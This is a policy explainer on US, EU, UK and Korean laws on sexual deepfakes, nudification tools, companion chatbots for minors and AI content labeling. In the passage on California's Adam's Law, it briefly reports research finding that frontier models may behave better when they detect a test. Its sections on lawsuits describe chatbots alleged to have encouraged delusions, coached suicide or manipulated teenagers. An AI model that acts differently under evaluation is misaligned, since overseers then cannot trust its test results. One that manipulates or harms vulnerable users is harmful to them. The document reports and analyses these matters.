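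According to Legisletter's *S. 146*, the Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on February 13, 2025 by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object. The House passed it on April 28 by 409 to 2, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The president signed it on May 19. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to set up their removal process.

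### Enforcement so far

The week before the platforms' deadline, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On May 19, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that enforcement had begun and opened its complaint site, which also accepts reports about platforms that have no removal process.

The agency then sent warning letters to 12 smaller, less reputable businesses, all nudify services, on May 20. In the letter from the FTC (2026), the head of its consumer-protection bureau wrote that staff had found potential violations, including having no way to request removal. He asked for a plan to comply within 48 hours and mentioned the $53,088 penalty.

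The Act does not ban running a nudify service, so the letter did not allege that doing so is illegal. A service could satisfy the removal section by adding a request form and honoring the requests. It is debatable whether the section covers a tool that delivers each image only to the user who ordered it, since such a tool may not host anything for a victim to find. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet, although its investigations usually stay private until it files or settles a case.

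Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. Local police charged him with misdemeanors in early 2025, but after his release he kept harassing his victims until the FBI took over the case. Investigators found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The Act's maximum is two or three years per offense, so the other charges probably account for most of the sentence. Several states have laws against AI-made intimate images, but Ohio has none specifically on deepfakes, so the federal Act gave prosecutors a charge aimed at the forgeries. The case shows that prosecutors can add the new crime to a stalking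 case, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who only published a single forgery.

In June 2026, the Justice Department also seized domains that hosted forged nude images of famous women, as TechSpot reported in *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### The DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act doesn't give victims a right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, which is still a bill, would let them sue individuals rather than platforms. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, lists its provisions. A person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it or shared it without consent, who requested and received it, or who held it intending to share it. Labeling the image as fake would be no defense. Victims could claim either their actual losses or damages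 of $150,000, which would rise to $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could sue under a pseudonym, and would have ten years to do so from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote. She said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on*, 2026). *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal to supporters from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, attributes the delay to Speaker Mike Johnson, who decides whether the bill reaches the floor. If the House does not vote before Congress adjourns, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

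Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) reports an anonymously sourced claim that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny a win to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its main House sponsor, before a possible presidential run. Raw Story is a partisan outlet and the claim is unconfirmed. Whatever the reason for the delay, bills on this subject do not always pass easily. This one had bipartisan support, a celebrity advocate and sympathetic victims, much like the Take It Down Act, but it still stalled for most of a year.

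### Offenses for making and viewing

Other countries punish conduct that the Take It Down Act does not cover. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offense to share an intimate image without consent, including one that only appears to show the victim. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offenses of creating such an image of an adult and of asking someone else to create it, so a person can break the law without publishing anything.

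South Korea went further in September 2024, after the discovery of Telegram chat rooms where users traded sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and colleagues. The National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing them to seven years.

A U.S. law against possessing sexual deepfakes would face a constitutional challenge. Cole notes that in August 2026 a federal appeals court panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. Deepfakes always depict a real person, so the ruling doesn't settle whether such a law would be constitutional, but it shows how closely American courts examine bans on private possession.

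### Bans on the tools

A Minnesota law passed in 2026 prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. The legislature passed it with one vote against, and the fine is up to $500,000 per violation. The ban took effect on August 1, and a court suspended it two months later.

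Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates and edits pictures, sued on July 27. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company claims that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and is too broad. The Justice Department supported xAI. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. He left the constitutional question for later and relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm.

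Frank's second order, quoted at length in Klasfeld (2026), *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, drew on a study that the anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN had given to legislators. The study found that users made about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images, or 190 a minute, in the first 11 days after a social media site launched a one-click AI image editor. Roughly 23,000 of the images showed children. At that speed, a law that applies only after a victim finds and reports an image will miss most of the images. Frank accepted that the state could reasonably conclude that acting after images circulate was not enough.

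The federal appeals court in St. Louis disagreed and put the law on hold on October 2. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), xAI told the court that Grok Imagine has rigorous protections against such images. The company has also begun suing users it alleges evaded those protections.

A similar European Union ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits selling or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever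 is higher.

General-purpose image generators can produce the same pictures as dedicated nudify apps, and the EU's ban is not limited to systems designed for the purpose, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Under the political deal described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it also applies to systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. Unlike the Take It Down Act, the ban therefore requires mainstream developers to build safeguards into their products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that altering an existing image does not count as manipulation under the ban if the change exposes no more of the person's intimate parts and does not alter the nature of any sexual activity shown.

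In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The proposal did not mention nudification, but the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban on it in 2026. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, meaning systems used in areas such as hiring and education or built into regulated products. The first of these duties would have applied from August 2, 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

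EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own process for adding prohibitions. It also criticizes the Omnibus for weakening other safeguards, such as those on sensitive personal data and real-world testing. The EU added a strict rule against a visible harm in the same law that delayed broader duties. This does not prove that legislators traded one for the other, but any assessment of the Omnibus as a victory for AI regulation should consider both.

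| Law | Who must comply | What it forbids or requires | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | Anyone who publishes online | No publishing NCII or threatening to | 2 years in prison; 3 if the victim is a minor | In force since May 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, removal part | Platforms | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation | In force since May 2026 |
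| DEFIANCE Act | People who make, share or solicit deepfakes | Compensation for the victim | $150,000 or $250,000 in set damages, or actual losses | Passed the Senate; no House vote |
| Laws of England and Wales | People who share, create or request | No sharing or creating without consent | 2 years in prison for the gravest sharing offenses | In force |
| South Korean law | Makers, distributors and viewers | No making, sharing, possessing or watching | 7 years in prison; 3 for possessing or watching | In force since 2024 |
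| Minnesota's tool ban | Developers and site operators | No letting users nudify identifiable people | $500,000 per violation | On hold since October 2 |
| EU ban | Sellers and users of AI systems | No systems for making NCII, or without reasonable safeguards against it | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since December 2 |

### The free-speech objection

Miers, a legal scholar, accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a serious harm but calls the Take It Down Act a "weapon of mass censorship." She objects to the removal duty, which is much broader than the crime. To convict someone of publishing an image, prosecutors have to show that it is not a matter of public concern and that the victim had not exposed the same thing in public. A removal request needs only a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. If some marchers at a protest were naked, publishing a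 video of them would probably not be a crime, but a marcher could still ask a platform to delete it.

The platform would have good reason to agree. It risks a fine if it keeps an image it should have removed, but the Act shields it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith because the posting looked unlawful. A small site with few moderators and 48 hours to decide will tend to delete whatever it is unsure about. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to be told about the request or to contest it. American copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets uploaders file a counter-notice to have material restored and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. The Take It Down Act has neither protection. For example, a rival could have an adult performer's videos removed by pretending to be her.

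Supporters can reply that speed matters more here than in copyright, because a film studio can recover its losses later but a victim cannot recall an image once thousands of people have saved it. The signature and contact details also help identify anyone who files a false request. The Act penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply", which gives platforms some room to reject plainly bogus requests.

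These replies justify a short deadline better than they justify the lack of a counter-notice process. Congress could let uploaders contest a removal while the image stays offline, and victims would lose little. It is hard to say whether abuse of the removal process is common, because the duty to remove images is only about half a year old and the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject.

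Tool bans raise a separate constitutional problem because they restrict what people can create as well as what they publish. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt, compares Minnesota's ban with the state's earlier law against sharing private sexual images, which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. That law applied only to intentional sharing without consent and had seven exemptions, including ones for journalists, artists and scientists. Masnick considers the new ban far too broad and thinks a law aimed only at AI-made child abuse material might have stood a better chance. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression also objected to some of the ban's wording.

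Laws that let victims sue the individual responsible draw less criticism of this kind. Fight for the Future supports the DEFIANCE Act partly because it is specific enough to protect lawful speech. But such a law works only if the victim can identify who made the image, and many creators are anonymous.

### Do these laws reduce harm?

There is little evidence on whether policies have changed the risk from deepfakes. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) made one of the few attempts to measure this in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They took 296 incidents that the media reported between March 2017 and September 2025, and adjusted the monthly counts for public attention and the availability of deepfake tools, both of which could raise the counts. They measured attention by Google searches, and availability by the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that users of the code-sharing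 site GitHub had given to eight popular projects. They then treated the adjusted counts as a signal of risk and compared them before and after a series of policy events.

The signal fell significantly, by 1.78 standard deviations, after TikTok adopted a deepfake policy in August 2020. It rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Later and broader measures, including the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 statement by governments on AI risk) and the EU's AI Act, either had no measurable effect or were followed by a rise. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules work when they apply to a point of control, such as a large platform, and fail when they would have to reach anonymous users one by one. If that is right, it favors removal duties and tool bans over general frameworks.

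However, the design cannot support so strong a conclusion. It compares periods before and after each event without a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the difference. Reported incidents were close to zero until the end of 2022, so the TikTok result is based on very few cases. The data also mix sexual deepfakes with fraud and political fakes. GitHub stars show that programmers noticed a project, but they are a poor measure of how many people use a nudify website.

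Abraham and colleagues' own check on their method gives further reason for doubt. They applied a similar analysis to self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report every collision, and compared the results based on media coverage with those based on the official reports. The two sets of results matched on a month's phase of risk 15% of the time, against about 10% by chance. Their deepfake result held up when they varied the model's settings, but varying the settings cannot correct for incidents that journalists never covered.

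The study also does not test the laws in this section. Its data end only four months after the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions took effect, eight months before platforms had to comply with the Act, and more than a year before the EU ban applied.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the EU ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million from the EU. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep such tools from spreading. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the Commission's requests fit Abraham and colleagues'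 point about control. The sites' operators may be hard to find or fine, while an app store or advertising network can cut them off from many of their customers.

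## What do the laws on companion chatbots and children require?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company for wrongful death and, as Fortune (2025) reports, described the relationship as emotionally and sexually abusive. The company agreed to settle with her in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether its chatbot caused his death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning and carrying out his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court.

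According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), state legislators held hearings about users who had come to rely on chatbots as companions, and about conversations with minors that turned to self-harm or became sexually inappropriate. There is concern about adults too. DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site in California, mentions growing reports of "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions. But most of the resulting laws give children the strongest protection.

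Many young people use these products. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, says in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026) that most teenagers have tried an AI companion. Its survey, which OPB covered in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (October 2026), found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026), Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether using chatbots causes loneliness or results from it.

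### New York and California in 2025

New York passed the first of these laws in its 2025 state budget, and it took effect that November. The law gives children the same protection as adults. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours afterward, that they are talking to AI. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

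Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on October 13, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), which compares it with two later laws, an operator must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing a minor sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

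SB 243 also forbids operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a hotline or text line. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

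Amendments to SB 243 added exemptions for video games and smart speakers and delayed some duties. CalMatters (2025) reports that child-safety advocates who had supported the bill came to think it conceded too much to the technology industry. Common Sense Media and another group, Tech Oversight, backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that they were "not foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that two industry groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, came to support SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network opposed both bills.

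Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he objected that such broad restrictions could amount to banning minors from using these chatbots. By then, the threat of the stricter bill had led part of the industry to support the milder one.

### Washington and Oregon

Washington's governor signed HB 2225 and Oregon's signed SB 1546 within about a week of each other in March 2026. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. They keep the basic elements of California's law and add rules on how a chatbot may interact with a child.

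Suppose a 15-year-old tells her AI companion that she is going to delete the app, and it replies that it will be heartbroken without her. SB 243 does not forbid that reply. Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent it. When a minor wants to leave, a chatbot may not simulate distress or loneliness, or otherwise try to arouse guilt. It also may not use variable rewards (praise or prizes at unpredictable intervals) to keep a minor engaged. Washington bans the same kind of guilt-tripping, along with other "manipulative engagement techniques" such as prompting a minor to come back for emotional support, mimicking a romance, encouraging secrecy from parents, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

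The girl gets this protection only if the law treats her as a minor. If she gave her age as 19 when she signed up but often talks about her tenth-grade homework, an operator in California could say it did not know she was a minor. In Oregon the duties also apply when an operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and those mentions of homework might be reason enough. Washington's rules apply to known minors and to chatbots directed to minors, a phrase the law does not define.

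The states also define companion chatbots differently. California and Washington define them by capability, so any chatbot capable of humanlike conversation and a continuing relationship may qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that this could include tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots. Oregon, like New York, covers systems designed to behave like companions, and only if they combine memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue. The difference matters for a product like ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a companion but some people use as one.

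| | New York | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Systems covered | Those that simulate a relationship through specified behaviors | Those capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Those capable of sustaining a humanlike relationship | Those designed to simulate a relationship through specified behaviors |
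| When rules for minors apply | No separate rules | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe it |
| Disclosure of AI | At the start | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start; no claiming to be human | If a reasonable person would think it human; always for minors |
| Reminders | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours for minors, with a prompt to take a break | Every 3 hours; every hour for minors | Every 3 hours for minors, with a prompt to take a break |
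| Crisis protocol | Detection and referral | Referral; evidence-based measurement of suicidal thoughts | Detection and referral, including for eating disorders; no describing how to self-harm | Referral to the 988 lifeline; further intervention if the user remains in distress |
| Sexual content for minors | No rule | No explicit images; no directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | No explicit content or "suggestive dialogue" | No explicit images, suggestions of sexual conduct, innuendo or simulated romance |
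| Techniques that prolong use by minors | No rule | No rule | Eight banned kinds, including excessive praise and promoting isolation | No variable rewards, guilt at leaving or simulated dependence |
| Reporting | No rule | Protocol online; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | Protocol and yearly number of referrals online | Protocol online; yearly public report |
| Who can sue, and for how much | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day | Injured people: actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Injured people and the attorney general, under consumer law; no set sum | Injured people: actual losses or $1,000 per violation |

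Washington's law imposes more duties than Oregon's but gives people less incentive to sue. A violation breaches the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets individuals sue only for an injury to their "business or property". A family whose child became withdrawn or suicidal might struggle to describe the harm in those terms. Oregon's law accepts a loss of money or property "or other injury" and offers a minimum award, so it may produce more lawsuits.

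Some of the duties are also hard to apply. Washington's law does not define excessive praise, so a chatbot tutor that often congratulates a struggling pupil might violate the rule. Oregon requires operators to provide "additional intervention" when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but the law does not explain what that means, so operators have to decide whether showing the hotline number again is enough. A failed Virginia bill would have required operators to try to alert emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases, but Oregon's law has no such requirement.

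### Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia

Republican states passed similar laws in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that all the state laws it compares include crisis referrals and reminders. Like California, Idaho and Nebraska require reminders every three hours only for minors. Georgia requires them for everyone and, like Washington, includes eating disorders in its crisis protocol.

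Georgia's SB 540 has two requirements that the West Coast laws lacked, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Operators must use age assurance before a user can reach a chatbot that may produce sexually explicit material, and they must provide tools that let parents manage a minor's privacy and safety settings. Age assurance can mean verifying a user's age, such as by checking an identity document, or estimating an age range from the user's face or behavior. Other states avoid the need to determine age by applying some restrictions to every user, which protects children who lie about their age but also limits what adults can do.

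Chatbot laws do not fit very well with the common picture in which Republicans favor age checks and parental control while Democrats put duties on companies. Idaho's and Nebraska's reminder rules resemble California's, and the law that California's Democrats passed in 2026 relies on both age assurance and parental controls. Georgia's approach does fit the picture, as does a US Senate committee vote in August 2026. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that the Commerce Committee divided 15 to 13 on age verification for pornography sites, which matches its balance of Republicans and Democrats, and the bill then stalled for lack of a quorum.

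### California's assessment before release

That law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom had signed it by mid-September 2026. It requires companies to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot before releasing it. That duty begins on July 1, 2027, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a digest by the bill tracker GovBuddy. Independent auditors will check whether operators comply and send their findings to the attorney general.

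Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children* lists the law's other requirements, among them:

- default settings for children that only a parent can change, including time limits, no notifications and limits on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations;
- notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when the operator knows that the child has harmed themselves;
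- reasonable measures against sexual material, romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulation that fosters reliance on the chatbot or isolation from family and friends;
- an incident-reporting system under the attorney general, and strict limits on advertising aimed at children in their chats.

Families can sue over failures in crisis referral, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs. Padilla's office does not include the risk assessment in that list. So if a company skips the assessment, it seems that enforcement would fall to the state and that a family could not sue until one of the listed failures occurred.

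The law named after Adam grew out of a ballot initiative on children and chatbots, which Common Sense Media proposed jointly with OpenAI, a defendant in the Raine case. The two organizations then halted the initiative in favor of the ordinary legislative process. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that SB 1119 and its twin, AB 2023, were intended to build on the initiative's framework.

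Other companies were warier, but they objected to the bill's terms rather than to having a law. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction. The final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

Adam's Law probably avoided the veto that AB 1064 met a year earlier largely because it is designed differently. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot if they could foresee certain harmful behavior from it, and no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a given kind of output. Adam's Law lets a company release a chatbot after assessing its risks, and makes the company liable if it fails to take reasonable measures. It also covers more kinds of harm than the final, narrowed version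 of AB 1064.

Some children's advocates thought legislators had conceded too much. In a letter on the 2026 bills, the University of San Diego's Children's Advocacy Institute objected that the bills protected children only from "severe" harm, and pointed out that nobody would let a toy manufacturer cause non-severe burns. The institute also wanted every risk assessment to consider whether the AI might cheat on the assessment, which it called "scheming". That concern comes from research on frontier models, where developers have found that a system may behave better when it detects a test. A companion chatbot built on such a model could therefore pass its safety tests and still behave worse in ordinary use.

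### Two packages in Congress

The US House and Senate have each advanced child-safety bills that cover chatbots, but they disagree about a part of the legislation that mostly concerns social media. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act in March by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed. The Democrats objected that the package would stop states from passing stronger laws and that it did not include a duty of care.

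The House bill, the KIDS Act, would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on particular dangers, such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), would instead impose a duty of care, which is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. That duty would apply to product design and cover harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. A regulator would mainly consider whether a company had sensible policies under the House bill, but under KOSA it could also consider whether an endless feed or constant notifications were a careless way to build a product for children.

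In June, the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a compromise that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep or pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care. The House passed the package 267 to 117 on June 29, under the same fast-track procedure as the Take It Down Act (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). That was 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority the procedure requires. The package would require parental controls for AI chatbots. It would also block private messaging for children under 13 and require age verification on pornography sites (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026).

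The compromise did not satisfy KOSA's supporters. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, argued that companies would use the House bill to defend themselves against the growing number of lawsuits over harm to children, because it would leave the industry without a duty to design its products safely. Pallone replied that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling", since states could go further. His argument is stronger for states like California than for states whose legislatures have not acted.

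On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills by voice vote. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists them as KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act, the CHATBOT Act and a bill on AI toys. K-12 Dive counted 76 Senate cosponsors of KOSA that day. The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up.

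The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative chatbot design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots, and restrict the use of minors' data to train AI models. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill without its private right of action, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that backs the bill. Earlier that year, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved another bill, the GUARD Act. As introduced, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age.

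None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Like the DEFIANCE Act, they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. Large majorities in both chambers want a law on children's online safety, and the chatbot provisions have drawn less opposition than the duty of care. But the House combined all the provisions in one package, so its chatbot rules depend on settling a dispute about social media.

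States have had more freedom to regulate chatbots than most other uses of AI. In his order against state AI laws, President Trump asked Congress not to override the states' child-safety laws. MultiState credits that exception with enabling both Republican and Democratic states to act.

### The attorneys general's suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits over alleged harms are also pending. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections"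 and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

States' long-standing laws against deceptive business practices cover claims that a company misled the public about safety, and they apply to ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a companion chatbot. A court could order penalties or changes to the product before most of the new chatbot statutes have been in force for a full year. But the case depends on what OpenAI told people. A company that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue this way, so the duties in laws like Oregon's matter more for that company.

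### Objections and replies

Privacy groups worry most about age checks. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that a law can lead to age checks without mentioning them. If a company is liable for how it treats users it "knows" are minors, it will want proof of age before anyone sues, and will probably ask for driver's licenses, passports or face scans. Adults would then have to identify themselves to use a chatbot, even to ask questions about health or sexuality that they would rather ask anonymously.

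California's Adam's Law relies on an age signal that a separate 2025 statute requires from phones and computers. Whoever sets up the device enters the user's age, and apps receive only an age bracket. This avoids collecting identity documents, but the signal is only as accurate as the age entered, so a teenager who sets up her own phone can claim to be an adult. Georgia's age assurance may identify her as a minor more often, but with less privacy for everyone.

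*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to Congress imposing one arrangement for parental controls on all households. Parents are usually the right people to tell when a child is in danger, and a parent who learns too late will reasonably ask why the company said nothing. But in some homes, the child is in danger from a parent. Washington's ban on encouraging minors to keep secrets from "trusted adults" has the same problem, because the law does not define the term and a chatbot cannot easily tell which adults a child should trust.

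Other critics doubt that the laws will work. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) describes many of the bills as social media rules carried over to a different product. She warns of moral panic and a patchwork of state laws, and prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, published the paper.

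Her criticism is strongest against the reminders. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that Character.AI already displayed a message above Setzer's chats saying everything its characters said was made up, and that the boy knew the chatbot was not a real person. Reminders correct the false belief that a chatbot is a person, which he does not seem to have held. The crisis protocols and the rules on manipulation more directly address what the families describe. The laws are also less of a patchwork than their number suggests, because most of them share a few basic duties, and a company can meet several at once by following the strictest version.

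The laws also restrict speech. Oregon and Washington bar chatbots from saying certain things to minors, including some that a person could lawfully say. Gluck notes that Oregon's limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence may raise First Amendment concerns. An operator unsure what "suggestive" means may also block conversations a teenager needs, such as questions about consent or contraception. Requirements to disclose plain facts are generally easier to defend in court than bans on content, so the reminders are probably the least likely provisions to be struck down, though they may also do the least good.

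In May 2025, Anne Conway, the federal judge in the Setzer case, let most of the claims against the companies proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If other courts agree, the content rules will be much easier to uphold. But hers was a preliminary decision by a trial court, and no appeals court will review it because the case settled. It also concerned a family's claim for damages, whereas a challenge to Oregon's law would test a rule that applies to every conversation with a minor in the state.

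Nobody has yet shown whether the laws reduce harm. New York's has been in force for 13 months and California's for 11, while Washington's and Oregon's have not taken effect. OpenAI and Meta announced changes to how their chatbots respond to distressed teenagers in September 2025, before any of these laws took effect, so even a clear improvement since then would be hard to attribute to the laws. Lawsuits and publicity may have contributed as much as the laws did.

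California's reports, which begin in July 2027, will give researchers the number of times each operator referred a user to crisis services. That number could rise because an operator gets better at detecting distress, more distressed people use its product, or it starts showing the hotline to anyone who mentions being sad. To learn whether the referrals help, researchers would need to know what users did next, and none of the four laws requires operators to find out.

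## What do the rules on labeling AI content require?

Labeling laws require companies to mark what their AI systems generate, so that people and software can tell it from a record of real events. Most of these laws forbid nothing else. The harm they address is deception. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a labeling bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a fake recording that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. He lost, though nobody has shown that the recording caused his defeat. The analysis also describes a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was a deepfake.

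### Visible labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a caption, logo or icon that marks content as made by AI. Anyone can read it, but it is also easy to crop out.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the time and the camera model. The leading metadata standard for AI content comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The generator writes a record of how it made the image, computes a short code from the image's exact contents, and signs both with a secret key. Software can later check the signature and recompute the code. If someone has changed the picture without adding a new signed entry, the recomputed code won't match the signed one. But as TechInformed points out, the signature can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

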